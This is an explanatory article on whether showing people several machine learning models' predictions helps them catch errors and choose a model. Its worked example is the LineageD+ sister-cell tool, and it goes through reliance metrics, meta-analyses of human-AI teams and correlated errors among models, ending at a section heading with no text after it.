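# Showing people the predictions of several machine learning models: does it help them catch errors and choose a model?

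## What it means to show a person several models' predictions

A machine learning model learns from examples with known answers and then predicts the answers for new cases. Developers can usually train several models for one task, and those models will disagree on some cases even when their overall scores are close. Many decision tools still show only one prediction. Others show several models' predictions side by side and let a person decide. Their designers hope the person will catch mistakes and work out which model to believe. A human-AI team is a person and one or more models working on the same decision, with the person deciding last.

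*Visualizing and Comparing Machine Learning Predictions to Improve Human-AI Teaming* (Hong, Maciejewski and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from plant biology. An embryo grows from a single cell by repeated division, and biologists reconstruct that history backwards from a microscope image. For every cell, they look for its sister, the cell that came out of the same division, then merge the two and continue with the cells that remain. A tool called LineageD+ shows the biologist five models' predictions of which cell is the sister. Three models might predict the neighbour on the left, for example, and two the neighbour above.

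The display might help a biologist notice that a prediction is wrong. A cell has only one sister, so if the five models split three to two, at least two of them are wrong, which anyone can see without knowing biology. Finding the right answer takes biological knowledge, because the true sister may be the majority's pick, the minority's pick or a neighbour that no model proposed. Deciding which model to trust in future is a separate task, since one cell is almost no evidence of how a model performs over thousands. A tool can help with some of these tasks and not others, so a biologist might spot every suspicious cell, correct each one by eye, and still not know which model is best.

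### Knowing the subject and knowing the models

The biologist is a domain expert, someone trained in the subject of the decision. Hong and colleagues write that most biologists are not familiar with machine learning and that it is not clear to them which model predicts best. Studying how embryos divide doesn't teach someone to interpret a test score, or to guess where a model will fail on images unlike its training examples. The people who built the models can do both, but often can't tell from looking at a cell that the proposed sister is absurd.

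This gap is also the reason to pair a person with a model. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who has cared for a patient for years and knows things about that patient that a model drawing on millions of records cannot know. That knowledge helps the doctor judge a single prediction, but it helps much less with choosing between models, where the relevant evidence is a table of test results.

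Experiments mostly leave out people with experience of the domain or of AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. Twenty of the studies used novices, and two used people with such experience.

### Measuring a model

The sister-cell task becomes a yes-or-no question if the model classifies each pair of neighbouring cells as sisters or not. The hypothetical counts below are for 1,000 pairs, of which 100 really are sisters.

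| Predictor | Sisters found | Sisters missed | False sisters | Non-sisters correctly rejected | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 20 | 880 | 94% | 60% | 75% |
| Model B | 90 | 10 | 50 | 850 | 94% | 90% | 64% |
| Always "not sisters" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 90% | 0% | undefined |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a model gets right, which for model A is 940 of 1,000 (60 plus 880). Recall is the share of actual positives that it finds (60 of the 100 sister pairs), and precision is the share of its positive predictions that are correct (60 of 80). The base rate is the share of cases in the data that belong to a category, here 10% for sister pairs.

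A low base rate makes accuracy a poor guide. The predictor in the last row has never found a sister and still scores 90%. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) used a real hospital dataset in which 13% of cases were deaths. Its most accurate classifier (a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories) reached 88% accuracy, and a rule that predicted survival for everybody would have reached about 87%.

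Models A and B have the same accuracy but make different mistakes, so which one a biologist should prefer depends on whether a missed sister is worse than a false merge.

### Measuring what the person does with a prediction

Overreliance is accepting a model's prediction when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. How often a person agrees with the model isn't enough to measure either, so researchers often ask for an answer both before and after showing the prediction. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines overreliance as switching from a correct initial answer to wrong advice. A person who keeps a wrong initial answer despite correct advice has relied too much on their own judgement. When the initial answer matches the prediction, the experiment gives no information about reliance.

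Discrimination is a person's ability to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. It is separate from the person's general willingness to accept predictions, and confusing the two is an easy way to misread an experiment. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, keep them apart with signal detection theory, a standard method from psychology. Let H be the share of correct advice that a person adopts when it conflicts with their own answer, and F the share of incorrect advice that the person adopts in the same situation. With z as the function that turns a share into a position on the normal curve,

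d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Discrimination, d′, measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong advice, and it is zero when the person adopts both equally often. The criterion, c, measures the person's general tendency to accept or reject advice, and it is positive when the person leans towards rejecting it.

Berger and colleagues applied this to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin cancer to fake videos. When the AI was right and the person had started out wrong, people switched 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person had started out right, they switched 20% of the time. These pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means that people were weak at telling correct advice from incorrect and strongly tended to keep their first answer. The AI correctly contradicted the person in 21% of all cases and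 incorrectly in 13%, so people lost roughly 14 correct answers per hundred cases through underreliance and about three through overreliance.

An interface that only made people follow the AI more often would have raised their accuracy here, because the AI was right 77% of the time, but it would not have helped them catch errors. To do that, an interface has to raise d′.

Overreliance is harder to define when a person sees predictions from several models. If five models split three to two, any answer disagrees with at least two of them, so a researcher has to specify whether overreliance means following a particular model when it is wrong or following the majority when it is wrong. If there are more than two possible answers, a person can also switch from one wrong answer to another.

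### What "improves teaming" has to mean

A claim that a display improves teaming is a claim about a comparison, and at least five conditions are relevant:

- the person alone
- the best single model alone
- the person with one model
- the person with several models
- the same models combined by a rule such as a majority vote, with no person involved

The weakest test of AI assistance is whether people do better with it than without it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, collected earlier experiments in which AI explanations had seemed to help. In one of them, people spotted deceptive hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with the AI. That was a gain of 23.5 points, but it was still 12.4 points below the 87.0% the AI scored alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that anyone can improve on their unaided score by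 always following an adviser that is more accurate than they are. The comparison with unaided people still matters where law or ethics rules out full automation by requiring a human decision.

Complementarity is the harder standard, because the team must do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues observed it on all three of their tasks, in studies with 1,626 people, using test cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Explanations added no significant benefit over displaying the AI's confidence. When the screen shows several models, the team must beat the best of them, which is a slightly unfair comparison because the biologist doesn't know in advance which of the five models is best. A display that lifts people to the level of the best model, without anyone telling them which one it is, is useful even though it falls short of complementarity.

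Neither of these comparisons isolates the effect of showing several predictions. To do that, researchers have to compare people who see several models' predictions with people who see one model's. If that one model is mediocre, the group with several may do better only because a better model was among them, so the cleanest design gives the control group the best model. Even then, better results could come from people's judgment or just from the extra information in several models. The comparison with a vote or an average helps separate these explanations. If the vote or average is as accurate as the people who saw all the predictions, their judgment has added nothing to accuracy beyond what a simple rule provides.

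The analysis so far ignores the person's time, which Bansal, Nushi and colleagues take into account. In their scoring, a correct decision earns 1, a mistake loses β, and solving the case oneself subtracts λ for the effort. A rational person whose own accuracy is a should then accept a recommendation whenever the AI's confidence is at least a − λ/(1 + β). For a person who never errs, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 75%. Below that, the person solves the case themselves, so the AI's accuracy on those cases doesn't matter. A less accurate AI can therefore be the better choice if it is confidently right more often.

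The evidence for that last step is weaker than the argument for it. On one artificial dataset, a linear classifier trained for the team's benefit lost 16.5 points of accuracy while the team's realised payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654. The realised payoff fell on all four real datasets, and the users were simulated. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) also uses analysis to reach a related conclusion, that a less accurate AI can support better decisions if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply. Ranking models by accuracy may therefore not rank them by how well they advise people, though it is unclear how often the two rankings differ in practice.

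### The record of human-AI teams so far

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. This makes it possible to compare results measured in different units, such as accuracy on images and errors on house prices. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07).

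The positive figure is probably somewhat inflated, because Vaccaro and colleagues ran standard tests for publication bias and found signs of it in the comparison with people alone. They found no such signs in the stricter comparison, where a preference for publishing successes would in any case make the result less negative.

The effects also varied widely around these averages. Tasks in which people chose between fixed options, like the sister-cell task, averaged g = −0.27. The team outperformed both the person and the AI when the person alone was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the pool shows this pattern with the same interface and an AI accuracy of 73% across tasks. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI on fake hotel reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the AI on bird photographs.

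Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. But when Berger, Analytis and colleagues sorted people within each task by skill, they found no systematic difference between high and low performers in how they used advice. This doesn't rule out the idea, because comparing people within a task isn't the same as comparing tasks, but there is little evidence for it yet.

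*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect either way among studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that the loss was fading. The 2024 team's update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) suggests that it was not. Across 420 papers on generative AI, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person and the AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes include the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the team checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The update excludes simple predictive models and shallow classifiers, so the 2024 figures remain the closer match for tools built on such models.

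Reviews of health care reach similar but less precise conclusions. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 studies, which found that AI generally helped clinicians but that full complementarity was rarer than expected. Most of the 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reported benefits, but their definitions of effectiveness were inconsistent. Pooling results generally calls for some caution, because *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 53 papers into five kinds of team and questions whether findings carry over between them.

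The most serious criticism of the 2024 result concerns learning. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind it and found that the typical study ran for one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. The estimated difference between person and AI together and the better of the two alone was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. When people also saw AI explanations, the gap was larger, with estimates of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain these gaps.

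The criticism matters most for choosing a model. In the three studies with case-by-case data, people learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from. A biologist who reconstructs past divisions from an image of the finished embryo may never get such a signal. The 2024 analysis cannot show whether seeing more models would make up for the missing signal, because Vaccaro and colleagues coded each experiment for features such as data type, explanations, confidence and type of participant, but not for how many models the person saw.

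## When disagreement between models points to a mistake

When models disagree about which cell is the sister, at least one of them is wrong. They can also all agree on the same wrong cell, so how much a person can learn from disagreement depends on how often the models are wrong together.

### Three models with independent errors

Suppose three models are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another. All three are right on 34.3% of questions (0.7³) and all three are wrong on 2.7% (0.3³). They therefore agree on 37% of questions, and when they agree, they are right 92.7% of the time (34.3/37).

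On the other 63% of cases, the models split two to one. Two models are right and one is wrong on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1% of all cases, so the majority is right on 70% of the splits. When the models disagree, the majority is therefore no more reliable than a single model is on an average case. Majority voting is still more accurate than a single model overall, with 78.4% of cases right (34.3 + 44.1), because a single model is right on only 56.7% of the split cases.

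A person could also use disagreement as a warning, by relying on one of the three models and checking its answer whenever another model disagrees. This would flag 91% of the model's errors (its recall), since both other models share only 9% of them. The precision is 43%, so more than half of the checks would find nothing wrong with the model's answer. The warning is useful but tiring, because the person would have to check 63% of cases.

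### The same models with shared errors

Now suppose all three models give the same answer on half of the cases, and that answer is right 70% of the time. On the other half, they err independently as before. Each model is still 70% accurate, so a table of test scores would look the same.

| | Independent errors | One shared answer on half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a unanimous answer | 37% | 68.5% |
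| Unanimous answers that are right | 92.7% | 76.1% |
| Split cases on which the majority is right | 70% | 70% |
| All cases on which the majority is right | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| One model's errors that all three share | 9% | 54.5% |

More than half of any one model's errors now cause no disagreement, so no display of disagreement can reveal them. The alarm's recall has dropped from 91% to 45.5%. Its precision is still 43%, so a person who checks the flagged cases would find errors at the same rate as before and have no reason to suspect a problem. On the screen, the models agree more often, which is easy to mistake for an improvement.

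Agreement between models is stronger evidence when a question has more possible answers, as long as the models' errors are independent. With four options and errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, three independent models would rarely all choose the same wrong answer, and a unanimous answer would be right 99.1% of the time. A biologist choosing among several neighbouring cells might get this advantage, but not if the models favour the same wrong neighbour.

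### Equally accurate models that differ

Models can disagree only if they differ, and models with equal scores often do. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. His simplest example was a regression that uses the best five of 30 variables. The five can be picked in about 140,000 ways, and many of the resulting equations usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman also found that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights, he got 32 distinct solutions of about equal accuracy. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that modellers therefore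 cannot determine which model generated the data.

The Rashomon set is the resulting group of models, which have about equal accuracy on a task but differ on individual cases. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) gives a formal definition, in which the set contains every model f of a chosen class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model:

R(ε) = { f : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε }

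L is the loss, a measure of how bad a prediction is, E is the average over the population, and ε is the tolerance. The formula restricts only the average loss, so two members can work differently inside and still make the same predictions. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, call this procedural multiplicity. They cite two credit-scoring models with identical predictions, so comparing the predictions would not reveal that explanations pointed to gender for one model and to income and tax payments for the other.

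Comparing models can reveal errors only if competing models of similar accuracy give conflicting predictions, which is called predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposed two measures of it. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one competing model contradicts the baseline model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if a developer replaced the baseline with a single competing model.

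Their small example has 100 data points and four classifiers, each wrong on a different 25 points. Any two classifiers disagree on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%. On every point, one classifier disagrees with the other three, so ambiguity is 100%. The example is also ideal for correcting errors, because the three that agree are always right, and a majority vote is therefore correct on all 100 points.

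Marx and colleagues fitted linear models to the real records of 5,380 people to predict rearrest. Among models whose error was at most one percentage point higher than the best model's, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across eight datasets of this kind, ambiguity at the same tolerance ranged from 4% to 53%.

The baseline shared most of its mistakes with even its most conflicting competitor. On a yes-or-no question, two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The baseline was wrong on 32.7% of the training cases, the competitor was wrong on 33.6%, and they disagreed on 16.8%. Both must therefore have been wrong on (32.7 + 33.6 − 16.8)/2, or about 24.8% of cases, which is three quarters of the baseline's errors. If the two models' errors had been independent, that share would have been about a third. The algorithm had picked this competitor for its conflicts,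 so a typical alternative would probably share even more of the baseline's errors.

The models that a developer trains may also differ less than they could. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 models with standard software instead of searching for conflicts, they measured 10% ambiguity and 7% discrepancy. Such a search is hard in general. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing a whole Rashomon set is usually intractable. Any tool will show only a handful of models from a much larger set.

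Models also tend to disagree about cases near the boundary between categories. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), ambiguity on artificial data rose from 1% to 21% as the two categories overlapped more, and many of the disputed examples lay near the boundary. The models disagreed less about unusual examples far from it, although a model can be wrong about those too. For some borderline cases, such as whether a particular person will be rearrested, there may be no information in the case that would settle the answer, so a person who investigates the disagreement may do no better than the models.

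### Why models make the same mistakes

Models for the same task usually learn from the same examples. If the people who labelled the training images consistently and wrongly marked a certain kind of neighbour as a sister cell, every model will tend to learn the mistake. If the same people label the test images, the mistake counts as a correct answer. Shared features have a similar effect. If a microscope image lacks the clue that distinguishes the true sister, no model that receives only this image can use the clue.

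Black and colleagues list the choices that make models differ: the input features, the training examples, the type of model and the random numbers that initialise it. Some of these differences are probably more useful than others for catching errors. Retraining a model from a new random start can change its answer on borderline cases, but it cannot correct a wrong label or supply a missing feature. A model trained on different data or features may get a case right because it has information that the others lack.

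### How similar the mistakes of language models are

Most of the recent measurements are of language models, because public leaderboards record hundreds of models' answers to the same questions. The figures may not apply to image classifiers such as the five in LineageD+, but they cover far more models than a typical decision tool could include.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same answer when both are wrong. It covered 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. On Helm, two models gave the same answer 60% of the time on average when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42.3% and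 12.7%. Two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on Hugging Face. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after controlling for shared companies and, on Hugging Face, shared architectures. When one model in a pair was a standard deviation more accurate, agreement was about 5.5 points higher on Helm and 1.4 points higher on Hugging Face. More accurate models also made more similar errors in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, though the right answer there was a human rating.

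Comparing models of different accuracy is tricky, because two good models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure that corrects for this:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of cases on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of cases, and two that are each 50% accurate would match on 50%. Both pairs have k = 0. In the copying example above, any two of the three models match on 79% of cases, compared with an expected 58%, so k = 0.5.

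Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, instead counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options, not only its top choice. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. This supports the result of Kim and colleagues, but it isn't a fully independent replication because both teams used the Hugging Face leaderboard. Both also relied mainly on multiple-choice questions.

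On multiple-choice questions, models often choose one wrong option more than the others, so measuring two models' agreement against random guessing exaggerates how alike the two are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they estimated chance agreement on a question from how often the other 36 models' wrong answers matched. After this correction, agreement averaged only about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

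The correction is right for deciding whether two models are unusually alike. It is less suitable for judging a display, because it treats a mistake that nearly all models make as part of the baseline, and people cannot detect such a mistake by comparing predictions. The uncorrected rates are more informative for judging a display, regardless of why the models agree.

Models' errors are also strongly correlated when they make numerical predictions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three language models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Part of any such correlation comes from the events themselves, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who gave it a low probability is wrong in the same direction.

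*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models on rough estimation questions, using 15 small models. The standard formula for the number of independent estimates that n correlated ones are worth is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of r = 0.591, averaging 30 estimates is equivalent to averaging about 1.65 independent ones. By the same formula, averaging five is equivalent to averaging about 1.5, so the first few models provide most of the benefit.

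Majority votes have a similar limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives it for equally accurate models whose errors depend partly on a common hidden factor. As the number of models grows, the vote's error rate approaches Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ), where α is each model's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine the errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the models are 70% accurate and ρ = 0.5, the majority is wrong on about 23% of cases even with a very large number of models. If their errors were independent, the rate would fall towards zero as more models were added.

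### When every model is wrong

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models in a group are wrong together. If three models are each wrong on half of the cases, and no two models' errors are correlated, all three could be wrong together on anywhere from none of the cases to a quarter of them. If the errors were fully independent, all three would be wrong on an eighth.

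Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measures the share of cases in which every model is wrong, called β. Any method that outputs one of the models' answers can be right in at most 1 − β of cases. The same limit applies to a person who only chooses among the predictions on a screen, but a biologist who finds the sister cell by eye can exceed it.

Chen found that all 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that this would happen on 2.1% of problems. With only 17 such problems, the 5.2% estimate is imprecise (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%), but the gap suggests that pairwise correlations can understate how often all the models in a large group fail together. A smaller group chosen from the same 67 models would have a joint failure rate at least as high.

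Some of these failures would show up as disagreement, because models can give different wrong answers to an open-ended problem. On a yes-or-no question, however, models that are all wrong must give the same answer. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four language models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about ten features of 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them (5.7%). A developer with labelled test cases could make the same count for any set of models before showing their predictions to users.

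Showing each model's confidence might not expose such errors either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models were highly confident when they gave the same wrong answers to difficult science questions. Possible causes, according to the paper, are common biases in training data, common misconceptions and flaws in the questions. The comparison used very few questions, however, and one of its tests, with 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant.

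Shared errors can also mislead a person when the models disagree. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. On the other 14.1% of questions that at least one model got right, a screen with all 15 predictions would have included the right answer but shown more predictions for a wrong one. A person who trusted a large majority would have done worse than one who followed the best model, which scored 90.5%.

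### Getting models to fail on different cases

Choosing models from different companies or families is an obvious way to reduce shared errors, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined 17 models that answer questions about images, including five from one family. On 2.5% of the questions, the majority was wrong although the best model was right, which the paper attributes to errors shared within families. In Chen's core set of 15 models, however, the average error correlation on a mix of benchmarks was only slightly higher within families (0.53) than across them (0.46). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no distinguishable difference.

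To find a better guide, Tieman and Markou used a compression program to estimate how much sequential structure two models' open-ended responses share, after removing the effect of character frequencies. Pairs that shared less structure also tended to share fewer errors on the benchmarks. The rank correlation between structural difference and shared errors was −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. The association is consistent but weak, and nobody has yet shown that picking models this way makes errors easier to catch.

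Changing the form of the task can make two wrong answers less likely to match. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), language models translated descriptions of programming tasks into formal specifications. Some pairs of specifications used one formal language and others used two. When both specifications in a pair were wrong, using different languages reduced how often they had the same wrong meaning, from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of tasks and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another.

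## How several predictions are put on one screen

LineageD showed biologists the predictions of a single neural network. The biologists told the designers that the network performed poorly, and they assigned the cells themselves. For the successor, LineageD+, the designers trained five models, displayed all their predictions and left the decision to the biologist (Hong, 2023, *Machine Learning Supported Interactive Visualization of Hybrid 3D and 2D Data*).

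### Working backwards through an embryo

Traditional software shows a 3D microscope image of an embryo as flat slices, so biologists search for sister cells slice by slice and write the pairs on paper or in a text file. Each round of merging sister cells undoes one round of divisions. If all the cells divided in step, an embryo of 64 cells goes back to 32, then 16, and eventually one, which takes 63 merges. An embryo of 256 cells takes 255.

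The work is slow because a cell often has a dozen or more neighbours. Mistakes also spread, because if a biologist merges the wrong two cells, the resulting parent never existed, and any sister they find for it is almost certainly wrong too. LineageD+ therefore predicts one round at a time, so the biologist can correct each round before asking for the next. The biologist can also build the top of the tree first, by drawing a loop around cells that descend from the same early cell. LineageD+ then pairs cells only within that group.

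The designers had only 93 embryos with hand-made trees, ranging from 2 to 256 cells. Hong considers this too few to train an optimal model, which would have made the display much simpler. Experts also sometimes build different trees for the same embryo. A talk on *Visualizing and Comparing Machine Learning Predictions to Improve Human-AI Teaming* presents the choice as one between creating the "best" model and letting users choose.

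Training more models doesn't remove either problem, because all five learned from the same 93 embryos and the same experts' labels.

### Five models and twelve features

None of the five models looks at the image. For every two neighbouring cells, the software calculates 12 numbers, called features, and the models see only these. Hong chose them by asking the collaborating biologists what they consider when they pair cells, and by consulting published rules of cell division:

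- the distance between the two cells' centres, compared with other neighbours in the same round
- the angle between the line joining the centres and the direction in which the shared wall faces (a small angle suggests sisters)
- how many neighbours each cell has (two features)
- the ratio of the cells' volumes
- the ratio of their surface areas
- how much of each cell's surface the shared wall takes up (two features)
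- how many layers deep each cell lies in the embryo (two features)
- the generation, and the number of cells in it (two features)

The five classifiers use these numbers differently. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that best separates sisters from non-sisters. K-nearest neighbours (KNN) finds the five most similar pairs in the training data and predicts from their labels. Gaussian naive Bayes treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence. The fifth classifier is a small neural network with two hidden layers.

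Each model predicts yes or no for each pair of neighbouring cells. It doesn't have to choose one sister per cell, so it can predict two sisters for the same cell, or none. This makes disagreement harder to read than if three models chose one neighbour and two chose another, because a model that rejects one neighbour as a cell's sister might not predict another.

Hong picked these classifiers because they can run and retrain in a web browser, which lets biologists select their own features and train new models without installing anything. Retraining still takes hours to days. Hong ruled out other kinds, such as XGBoost, because they needed extra software or couldn't train live. Hong did not base the choice on how differently the models would fail. The five models use different methods, but all depend on the same 12 features.

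Cell shape might supply information that these features leave out. *Deep learning of geometrical cell division rules* (2025) trained a neural network to predict, directly from the shape of a mother cell, how it will divide, and evaluated the network on embryo cells of *Arabidopsis*, a common laboratory plant. The network needs a known mother cell as input, so it would have to be adapted before it could propose which cells are sisters, but its mistakes might overlap less with those of models that rely on a fixed list of measurements.

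### What the accuracy scores hide

The 93 embryos yielded 47,132 pairs of neighbouring cells, of which 3,740 (7.9%) were sisters. A program that labelled every pair "not sisters" would therefore be 92.1% accurate. To stop the models from learning to do this, Hong rebalanced the training data by randomly repeating some sister pairs and leaving out some non-sister pairs (over-sampling and under-sampling).

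Hong measured accuracy and recall with 50-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into 50 parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other 49. Hong didn't report precision, but it can be calculated from the other two scores. The random forest was 94.24% accurate, so it made about 2,715 errors. Its recall was 44.20%, so it found 1,653 sister pairs and missed 2,087. The remaining 628 errors must be false sisters, meaning pairs wrongly labeled as sisters, which gives a precision of 1,653/(1,653 + 628), or 72%. The last three columns below come from this calculation.

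| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Sisters missed | False sisters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.2% | 44.2% | 72% | 2,087 | 628 |
| SVM | 94.2% | 61.0% | 64% | 1,460 | 1,259 |
| KNN | 93.4% | 52.4% | 60% | 1,781 | 1,320 |
| Neural network | 93.3% | 67.4% | 57% | 1,218 | 1,940 |
| Naive Bayes | 92.1% | 84.2% | 50% | 590 | 3,147 |
| Always "not sisters" | 92.1% | 0% | undefined | 3,740 | 0 |

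Naive Bayes finds 84% of the sisters, although it makes only about two fewer errors than the program that never finds one. The random forest has the highest accuracy but misses more than half of the sisters. A biologist who planned to check the candidates by eye would probably prefer naive Bayes, even though half of its proposals are wrong. Someone who planned to accept proposals without checking them would be better off with the random forest.

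The derived columns assume that Hong tested the models on the natural mix of pairs, in which 7.9% are sisters. The thesis doesn't say whether the test data were rebalanced too, but sisters can't have made up half of the test pairs. The random forest missed 55.8% of the sisters, so its accuracy would then have been at most 72.1%, and it was 94.24%. That accuracy is possible only if sisters made up no more than 10.3% of the test pairs. The natural 7.9% is the most likely share, but a slightly different one would change the precision noticeably.

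Hong also doesn't say whether pairs from the same embryo could appear in both the training and test data. If they could, the scores probably overstate how well the models will work for a biologist, who will use them on embryos that weren't in the training data.

### From five votes to one pairing

LineageD+ gives each proposed pair a score. It multiplies each model's yes by the model's accuracy and by a weight that the biologist can change, then averages across the five models:

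s = (1/5) Σ wᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is 1 if model i votes yes and 0 otherwise, aᵢ is the model's accuracy, and wᵢ is the biologist's weight for the model, which starts at 1. LineageD+ then discards pairs that score below 0.4.

Hong says this cut-off of 0.4 means that at least two models must agree, but with the averaging as described and the default weights, a proposal would need three votes. The two most accurate models together give only (0.9424 + 0.9423)/5 = 0.377. Two votes would be enough if they were not multiplied by accuracy, since 2/5 is exactly 0.4. If the total were divided by the sum of the five accuracies instead of by five, only five of the ten possible pairs of models could pass a proposal. The thesis therefore leaves it unclear whether two votes are enough.

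The difference could be large. If the models' errors were independent, at least two models would vote yes on about 94% of true sister pairs, and at least three on about 72%. The real figures depend on how much the errors overlap, which Hong doesn't report.

The remaining pairs can still conflict. Cell A's most likely sister might be B, while B's most likely sister is C. LineageD+ compares the two pairs and keeps the more probable one.

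Accuracy weighting barely changes the score, because the accuracies are so close. A yes from the random forest counts for 0.942 and one from naive Bayes for 0.921. For models with independent errors, there is a standard formula for the weight that a yes should carry relative to a no:

weight = ln[ r(1 − f) / (f(1 − r)) ]

In this formula, r is the model's recall and f is the share of non-sister pairs that it wrongly proposes. The table implies weights of about 4.2 for naive Bayes, 4.0 for the random forest and the SVM, 3.8 for the neural network and 3.6 for KNN. Naive Bayes would have the most weight instead of the least. But these weights are also fairly close together, so the correction would probably change few of the pairings.

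Weighting by accuracy therefore does little harm to the combined score, but it can mislead a biologist about the individual votes. The random forest's positive predictions are right 72% of the time, and those of naive Bayes 50% of the time. When the random forest predicts that a pair are not sisters, they are sisters about 4.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% for naive Bayes. A biologist therefore has more reason to look again at a pair that naive Bayes alone rejects than at one that the random forest alone rejects, but the weights make the two models look almost interchangeable. A separate panel lists each model's accuracy and recall, so an attentive user could work some of this out, but most biologists don't have the training to do so.

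### The tree, the half-ring and the pop-ups

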